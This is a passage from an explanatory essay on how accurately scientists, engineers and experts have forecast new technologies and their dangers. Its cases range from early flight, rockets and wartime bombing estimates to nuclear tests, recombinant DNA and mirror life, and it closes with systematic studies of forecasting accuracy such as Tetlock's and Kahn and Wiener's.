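Engines weighing 8 to 11 pounds per horsepower already existed, so a fixed-wing machine had a wide margin even if his estimates were too hopeful. He warned that the shares were guesses and that climbing would take extra power. After the 1902 season, the Wrights looked for an engine weighing no more than 20 pounds per horsepower.

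Chanute thought the hardest remaining problem was balance, since almost every practical experiment had failed for lack of it. He advised learning to control a glider in the wind before adding a motor, which is what the Wrights did. Newcomb said almost nothing about balance, though the Wrights spent much of their effort on it.

### Two expensive failures

Some failed attempts to build aeroplanes gave the sceptics good evidence. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun and had made the 8-pound engine, put 300 horsepower into an enormous steam aeroplane with 5,500 square feet of surface. According to Chanute, he hoped it would hold up seven tons. *The Secret of Flight* describes how in 1894 it rose, travelled a few feet and collapsed, after which Maxim declared success in theory and gave up. He had solved the problem of power and assumed that the rest would follow. Newcomb took Maxim's decision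 to stop as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam model more than half a mile in 1896. He then built a machine roughly four times as long to carry a man, with money from the War Department. Its engine was superb, at about four pounds per horsepower, but on 7 October 1903 the machine fell into the Potomac River as soon as it left its launching platform. Langley blamed the launching gear, though others have blamed a frame too weak for its size, which is the kind of problem Newcomb's law predicts when someone enlarges a model.

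Two days later the New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and mocked the pilot, Charles Manly, for wearing a cork jacket. It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years. This was a joke based on how long birds might have taken to evolve, but the editorial also relied on a serious point about the weight and strength of materials. Langley's machine broke up during a second launch on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

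### What the builders expected

The builders were much better at judging whether flight was possible than at judging when it would come. In August 1901 the Wrights went home from Kitty Hawk discouraged, because their new glider had only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur then made a forecast that survives in three versions:

- In a written account, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but "not be within our lifetime".
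- In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years.
- Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly".

All three versions are later recollections. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints the first and third together without choosing between them. Wilbur's own two versions deserve more trust than Orville's, which is the most quotable, and in neither does Wilbur call flight impossible. Even so, he was badly wrong, since he and his brother flew 28 months later. He told the Paris audience that he had avoided making predictions ever since.

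In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Two years earlier, French rivals had said they would surpass the Wrights within three months, which was certainly too hopeful. Later in January 1908, Henri Farman won a prize in France for flying 500 metres out and back after three failed attempts, as *Editorial Comment* reported in a New Zealand periodical. Wilbur had probably been too dismissive, but whether Farman's flight proved him wrong depends on what counts as solving the problem, because Farman's machine had no proper means of keeping its wings level.

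In another letter to Chanute, dated 16 January 1908, he predicted more accurately that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years, as they did during the First World War. But Today in Science History quotes Orville as saying in 1923 that the brothers could never have imagined thousands of aircraft fighting one another so soon.

In 1894, Chanute declined to predict when people would fly, saying only that success would come "perhaps at no very distant day". He expected speeds of 40 to 60 miles an hour at first and eventually 100 to 150. He thought flying machines would seldom carry more than three to ten passengers, because weight grows as the cube of size. Airliners now carry hundreds. Chanute underestimated their capacity because he relied on the same law that led Newcomb to doubt that people would fly.

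Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about two thousand glides and measured the lift of curved wings. *The Problem of Manflight* (Means, 1894), a ten-cent pamphlet, showed him in the air on its cover, in a drawing copied from an instantaneous photograph of one of the glides. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896.

### Who was the insider before there were aircraft?

Newcomb and Le Conte were eminent scientists, but neither had worked on flight. Kelvin had a better claim to expertise because he had done important research on the motion of fluids, the science on which flight depends. But scientists could not yet calculate the lift of a curved wing from the theory of his day, so his expertise did not extend to whether a flying machine could work.

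The glider builders had measurements from their own tests. In late 1901 the Wrights tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wooden wind tunnel and found serious errors in the published figures for air pressure. In September and October 1902 they made over a thousand glides. They saw the result of each one within seconds, which is close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for skilled judgement. By the end they could predict how a machine would perform before building it. They had no such practice in forecasting the date of the first flight, and Wilbur's own forecast was wrong.

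The builders' optimism was weaker evidence than their data. People who thought flight impossible did not build gliders, so a poll of experimenters would have found nearly everyone hopeful in any decade, including those in which everyone failed. A newspaper reader in 1903 would have learned more by comparing each side's numbers. Chanute published a book with engine weights, lifting power and a margin for error, while Newcomb gave a ratio but never applied it to a machine that could carry a person.

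In October 1908, while Wilbur Wright was flying before crowds in France, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

### Rockets

In a January 1920 editorial, the New York Times ridiculed Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had suggested that a rocket could reach the moon. The newspaper claimed that a rocket would not work in space because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard lacked knowledge taught in high schools. The first claim is a mistake in elementary physics. A rocket throws gas backwards and gains an equal momentum forwards, so it needs no air. Goddard had already fired small rocket chambers in a vacuum and measured the thrust. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the moon.

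When Richard Woolley arrived in Britain in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he called space travel "utter bilge", mainly because he thought nobody would put up enough money. He also thought the same sum would teach people more if they spent it on telescopes. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later. Woolley may well have been right about telescopes, but whether governments would pay for space travel depended on the Cold War, and his expertise in astronomy did not help him predict that.

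### Clarke's law and the sceptics who were right

Arthur C. Clarke, a British science-fiction writer who had promoted space travel since the 1930s, collected many of these cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He distinguished failures of nerve, in which someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply, from failures of imagination, in which someone reasons correctly from the known facts but a vital one is still undiscovered. Clarke put Newcomb in the first group and Rutherford in the second. The distinction is useful because a careful reader can sometimes catch a failure of nerve in advance by checking the argument against published data, whereas no such check in 1933 would have revealed nuclear fission.

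He also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Age explains little of the doubt about flight. Newcomb, a doubter, was 68 in 1903, but Langley and Chanute, who both worked on flying machines, were 69 and 71.

A bigger problem with the evidence for the law is that people remember an eminent scientist's "impossible" when it turns out to be wrong. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was already using Newcomb as the example of an authority who had blundered. Lists of such mistakes also include some that nobody made. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) claims that Kelvin called X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before their discovery, and said in 1897 that radio had no future. Yet The Spectator (1902) reported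 a speech in New York in which he said he expected wireless telegraphy across the oceans to succeed shortly. The same list claims that he announced the end of discovery in physics, but OpenMind says he did not and points to similar remarks by the physicist Albert Michelson.

Lists of failed predictions rarely include sceptics who were right. Scientists have long rejected perpetual-motion machines, and no inventor has proved them wrong. An 1848 Scientific American article, described by Ptak (2021), discussed flying machines and perpetual motion together, which suggests that the two could look similar at the time. In the 1890s Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb recalled that enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, while more cautious people thought it worth a try. The scientists were right, because an explosion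 does not supply the moist air that rain requires.

Newcomb was also right to dismiss a plan for a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell. To float, a steel sphere would need walls about one twenty-thousandth as thick as its radius, or half a millimetre for a sphere twenty metres across. The atmosphere would press on every square metre of it with the weight of ten tonnes. A larger or smaller sphere would need walls in the same proportion, so the stress in them would be the same. This argument applies to plain metal shells of every size, so it is broader than his argument against aeroplanes, which applied only to exact copies of one machine.

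## How well did insiders judge the dangers of what they were building?

The arguments about flight and rockets were over whether a machine could work. Judging how much harm a working machine will do is a different task, and insiders have sometimes greatly overestimated the harm and sometimes underestimated it.

### Deaths from bombing

Between the wars, British officials had to plan for a long attack on their cities by a large bomber fleet, which no country had yet faced. Their figures came mainly from the Air Staff, the officers who directed the Royal Air Force, including its bombers. According to *The Expected Attack* by Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of wartime social policy, the Air Staff estimated how many tons of bombs an enemy could drop, then multiplied that by the number of casualties per ton.

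The casualty multiplier came from the First World War, when German bombs caused about 16 casualties per ton across Britain. In crowded London, sixteen night raids caused 52 casualties per ton and two day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

The estimated tonnage then grew with the German air force. In 1924 the planners expected 100 tons of bombs on London in the first day. By 1937 the estimate was 644 tons a day, and up to 3,500 on the first day. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed that a sixty-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, these figures imply 600 tons a day.

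Titmuss compares the forecasts with the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress*:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
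| Houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

Some of the gap has innocent explanations. Germany did not attack London at the outbreak of war, and shelters and evacuation saved lives. Planners also had a duty to prepare for the worst. But Titmuss thinks the difference in casualties per ton is too large for technical reasons to explain, and he blames uncritical use of old evidence and a lack of research. The government had been unwilling to pay for studies of the effects of high explosive.

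The multiplier also gained authority as people forgot where it came from. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know its origin, according to *The Expected Consequences*, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it with the Air Staff. Officials used it to calculate that the dead would need 20 million square feet of coffin timber a month, so they considered mass graves instead. When reports from Barcelona in March 1938 gave 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs, the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its own figure to 72 casualties per ton.

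Outsiders who relied on the same few raids predicted no better. Time quotes J. B. S. Haldane, the biochemist who had doubted atomic energy, citing the German raids on England in 1917–18 and the bombing of Barcelona to show how much worse the next war would be. A 1939 Air Raid Defence League pamphlet implied 67 casualties per ton of bombs.

Mental health specialists made even less accurate predictions. In 1938 a committee of eminent London psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million psychiatric cases in six months. When the bombing came, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950). The psychiatrists knew a great deal about neurosis, but neither they nor anyone else had much experience of how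 people in a city behave under months of bombing.

The same planners underestimated how much housing each ton of bombs would damage. For every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily. About 2.25 million people had become homeless by June 1941. The scale of the problem surprised the authorities, who had prepared for mass death and panic but had thought much less about how to house survivors.

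### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists working on the American atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier version in 1943.

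"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. Fusion can spread through the air only if it adds energy faster than the air loses it. Where data were missing, the report used the most dangerous plausible value. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the report assumed that they would react whenever they collided with enough energy. Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature.

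At the highest temperatures they considered, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of less than three. But only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures, and as the hot region grew, electrons would lose energy to light in another way. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that some other way of burning remained a distant possibility.

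According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew before the first test in July 1945 that the atmosphere could not catch fire, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. But James Conant, one of the leaders of the bomb project, saw a much longer flash than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. In October 1945, Edward Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations.

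Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, raised a similar worry in 1946 about exploding a bomb under water. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the argument for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The insiders were right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a self-sustaining explosion in the sea would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it. Their calculation is better evidence than the world's survival of the tests, because nobody would have lived to observe the other outcome.

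### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted five to six megatons, according to Brookings, but the yield was 15. They had underestimated how much energy their fuel, a lithium compound, would release. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope they were counting on, but the rest reacted too.

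Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached three inhabited or occupied atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. In *Castle Bravo*, a history based on official records, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the unexpected yield, which people often blame, was not the cause. Both men worked for institutions involved in nuclear weapons, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test, but their account does not flatter those people.

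Eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force a maximum yield for safety planning, a figure they did not expect the test to reach but could not rule out. It was high enough to allow for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to use an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's higher limit may have saved lives.

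By one account, Castle Bravo's fallout would have reached inhabited islands even if the yield had been as predicted. Castle Union, a seven-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud 94,000 feet high and 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's. The important high-altitude winds during Bravo were within about ten degrees of the forecast, although Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a change in the wind.

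At a briefing the night before the test, the commanders discussed the people of Rongelap. They decided that fallout should not reach them, because the winds would take 12 to 15 hours to carry it that far. The task force's wind forecast was roughly correct and its maximum yield estimate covered the actual yield, but it misjudged where the debris from such an enormous cloud would fall, and this put the islanders in danger.

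Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* reports that one device in the test series, Koon, yielded far less than predicted, while two others yielded more than twice what was predicted.

In their calculation about the atmosphere, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out an upper limit, while the Bravo prediction was a best guess. The success of the first and the failure of the second are therefore not directly comparable. An upper limit can still hold when many of the numbers behind it are wrong, because each uncertain number is already set to a dangerous value. It gives much less protection against a reaction that nobody has included, which is the kind of mistake the Bravo designers made with lithium.

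In 2010, Toby Ord and colleagues argued that an estimate of a very small risk has to include the chance that the safety argument behind it is flawed. As an invented example, suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of that quality contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Readers should therefore consider how often similar arguments fail, as well as what this one concludes.

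### Biologists who stopped their own work

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique the year before, both signed. The signatories worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people.

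The letter gave no probability. Its signatories reasoned from what such bacteria might conceivably do, and acknowledged that they had little experimental evidence. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and a few would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines the following year.

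Evidence began to replace guesswork in June 1977, when specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into the cause of an epidemic. The strain survives poorly in the human gut, and causing disease requires many traits working together. Other researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years.

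Laboratories and drug companies have since used recombinant DNA on an enormous scale without causing a known epidemic. The people who built the technology had therefore overestimated the danger of ordinary experiments. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the letter had delayed the restricted experiments for only about seven months, and the rules that followed were easy to loosen. Most of the signatories were molecular biologists, but their question was largely about infectious disease, and experts in that subject supplied much of the reassurance.

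Asilomar's organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the later safety record is little evidence of how well the participants would have judged that danger.

### Machines that copy themselves

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, was the leading advocate of building machines the size of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he also warned about such machines if they could copy themselves. If each one took a thousand seconds to make a copy, a single machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler imagined these machines escaping and consuming living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

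The best-known reply came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued that Drexler's machines could not work. To control a chemical reaction atom by atom, he said, a machine would need many tiny "fingers" in a very small space. The fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms, and too sticky to let go of what they held.

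Drexler answered in a published 2003 exchange that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley replied that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. They never settled the matter. Smalley also complained that Drexler was frightening children. Smalley had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, so he had reason to worry about public alarm, though that does not make his chemistry wrong.

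In a joint report on nanotechnology in July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about tiny manufactured particles and tubes that people might breathe in. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. Drexler had moderated his own warning in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines able to survive in the wild, so nobody was likely to make one by accident, though someone might do it on purpose.

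Nobody has built the machine, so the forecast of harm has never been tested. Smalley's expertise as a chemist was relevant to whether the machine could exist. If he was wrong about that, his expertise would not have helped him much in predicting how the machine would spread or whether people could stop it.

### The scientists who warned against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Some biologists hoped to create bacteria made entirely of the opposite forms. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" because a mirror cell would amount to a second tree of life.

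In December 2024 she became the first-named author of a warning against it, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The 38 authors argued that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the organisms that prey on bacteria. They could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of species. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerges that doing so would be safe.

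As with Asilomar, the authors had no cases to count, so they argued from known mechanisms. But they had brought in specialists on the relevant hazards from the start, including immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity experts. They also gave their warning early; two of them estimated in Think Global Health that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

The warning is more credible because some of its authors gave up a goal of their own. According to Common Dreams, Adamala had been working on a mirror cell and had changed direction the year before. The sacrifice was limited, however, because the authors saw few benefits that only mirror bacteria could provide, and they wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue. A group that had to give up a profitable product might have found the same evidence less persuasive.

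Much of the debate since then has been about which research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues want to restrict some of the steps that lead towards a mirror organism, as well as the organism itself, because they expect that someone could easily remove any safety features built into the first one. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, argued in 2025 that a mirror organism is still a long way off and that restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Zhu is also an insider, with a stronger interest in keeping the research open. As with grey goo, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

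### Counting false alarms

Famous cases cannot show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes an attempt to find out. An earlier volume (2001) described only hazards that people ignored for too long. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples.

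In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a small number of books and websites, and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

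| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in preserved meat |
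| Real false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to approve; and a crop disease that the US Department of Agriculture wrongly expected to devastate the maize harvest for a second year.

Swine flu shows how specialists in a hazard can misjudge it. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that one was due. The leading experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger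 was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths. Although the epidemic never came, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong given what people knew. They have a point, since a small chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify an expensive precaution. Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept most of that protection at less risk, although distributing it after an outbreak began would have taken time.

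Hansen and Tickner examined 88 accusations of overreaction, mostly by critics of regulation, and found that four held up. That result measures how reliable the critics were. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* reported the findings as showing that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false", but the review cannot show this because it did not take a sample of all warnings and follow them to see what happened.

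Even that figure depends on how a false alarm is defined. Among the cases Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or false alarms, 4 out of 32 were false alarms. If all the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was also false, but they did not count it because no government restricted the vaccine. That rule makes sense for a study of overregulation, but someone who wants to know how far to trust warnings should count the MMR fear as a mistake. Some of the other classifications are also debatable. For instance, Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe.

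The list also leaves out most of what matters for a technology that does not yet exist. Almost all of the 88 cases concern products or pollutants that people had already encountered, so researchers could study their effects. The list omits the recombinant DNA guidelines, which are among the clearest examples of scientists relaxing a precaution as evidence came in. And if a warning persuades everyone not to build something, nobody may ever gather the evidence that would show the warning was false.

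### Which way the errors run

Insiders have misjudged danger in both directions. The Air Staff, the biologists of 1974 and the influenza experts of 1976 overestimated a danger, while the Bravo task force underestimated one. Some insiders' warnings also proved right, including Szilard's about the chain reaction. Five well-known cases and a list compiled from critics' complaints are not enough to say which mistake is more common.

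These cases suggest when insiders are likely to overestimate a danger and when they are likely to underestimate it. The overestimates came from people preparing for something new and frightening with very little data. They had good reason to consider the worst case, but British officials went on to treat it as the expected one. The underestimates involved things that people had left out of their estimates, such as a reaction in the lithium, the reach of a huge cloud or the number of families without a home. Hansen and Tickner cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's explanation that risk assessors usually count the risk from hazards they have not identified as zero. She also notes that many assessors have a stake in the technology.

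An insider about to carry out a project is more likely to miss a danger than one deciding whether to begin. The Bravo commanders had a device in place, thousands of people waiting and a break in the weather. The biologists at Asilomar and the scientists who warned about mirror life could wait, and they used the time to look for things that might go wrong.

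## What do systematic studies show that famous anecdotes do not?

People remember predictions because of how they turned out. Suppose eminent scientists call 200 proposed inventions impossible and are right about 190 of them. If a writer collects only the ten mistakes, readers will conclude, as Clarke did, that an eminent scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. Stories about successful predictions have the same flaw. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right and will look gifted to anyone who never hears about the rest.

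For a systematic study, a researcher has to choose the forecasters before checking how they did, gather all their predictions, and score every one by the same rules. Scoring is often the hardest part because people used to word forecasts loosely. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know whether anyone can forecast decades ahead, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. To score it, a researcher must first decide how often a reliable forecast has to be right.

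### Political experts and simple rules

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock persuaded 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. By 2003 he had about 28,000 forecasts, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

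Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same, so Tetlock could compare the experts with crude forecasting rules. One rule gave each answer a third of the probability, and others used base rates or assumed that recent trends would continue. The experts were barely more accurate than the equal split and less accurate than the rules that extended trends. Formal statistical models did better still. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

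The "newspaper readers" in Kahneman and Klein's summary of this work were experts answering questions outside their own specialty. Tetlock likened them to attentive readers of the press. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings did much worse. So general knowledge of politics helped a lot, but specialising in the country or topic in question added almost nothing.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out the easy questions, on which experts would have agreed and been right. Caplan's point limits Tetlock's result to questions that divide experts. But those are the questions on which outsiders most need to know whom to believe, and the danger of AI is one of them.

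Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy, but thinking style mattered. Tetlock used two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs but still did worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

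Hedgehogs also make more extreme forecasts, so now and then one of them is spectacularly right, and that is the forecast people retell.

### Marking the futurists

Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics. One of the few lists of technology forecasts long enough to score is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The list names a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and human hibernation lasting months or years.

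For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the panel accepted about 45% of them. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing had been falling steadily for years and continued to fall, so Kahn and Wiener could ask what people would do with cheap computers. Their forecast about hibernation had no comparable trend behind it.

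Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took "very likely" to mean 90% to 95% and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Someone who gave all hundred innovations a 90% chance and saw 45 of them arrive would have a Brier score of about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's heads, agrees that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but thinks that getting 45% of such specific predictions right took some skill.

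Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and hired Arb Research, a small consultancy run by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files covering roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions and had contractors score them. The results below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and exclude 69 that were too ambiguous to score.

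| | All predictions | Only about what technology could do | Rated difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 right (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 right (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. One of Heinlein's predictions about the common cold was bound to be right, because he predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would have conquered it.

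All three did better when they predicted only what technology could do than when they also predicted its effects on the economy or culture. Forecasts of harm from a technology usually include predictions about such effects.

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He had a reason to hope for that result, because he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. He published the full list for readers to check, and Arb offered five dollars for each cell that someone persuaded it to correct. But most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them their author's average time horizon. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty decades later, when it is hard to judge what would have surprised a reader in 1950.

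A futurist's score can depend more on who grades the predictions than on who made them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts very rapid technological progress, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. A 2013 project that graded his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true as false. A software engineer who checked a list often cited in support of the 86% figure judged only 7% of its predictions correct. The engineer also graded the futurists on a Wikipedia list and gave none of them more than 10%, though several had been too vague to grade.

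The same engineer found better forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions about software right, and the Microsoft executives who wrote internal memos about the internet in the 1990s. The engineer thought they succeeded because they knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. That may be true, but the engineer picked them from memory as people who had been right, and anecdotes chosen that way are misleading.

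A hit rate also means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's questions, reported winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly waited for other people to say something unlikely and then bet against them. This takes good judgement, but someone who does it will rarely predict a large change early.

### Experts and trend lines

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, even if the date was wrong. Fye and colleagues concluded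 that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. The Wright brothers fit this pattern because they correctly predicted flight but got the date wrong.

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues checked forecasts of the costs of energy technologies, such as solar power, against actual costs in 2019. They compared probability forecasts that specialists had given in earlier surveys with forecasts they produced from simple models using only data available beforehand.

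One of the models was Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. In this model, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the cost is *C*₀ when the world has made *x*₀ units, then after *x* units it is *C*₀(*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵇ, where *b* describes how fast producers learn. With a 20% fall per doubling, *b* is about 0.32, and five doublings reduce the cost to about a third of its original level.

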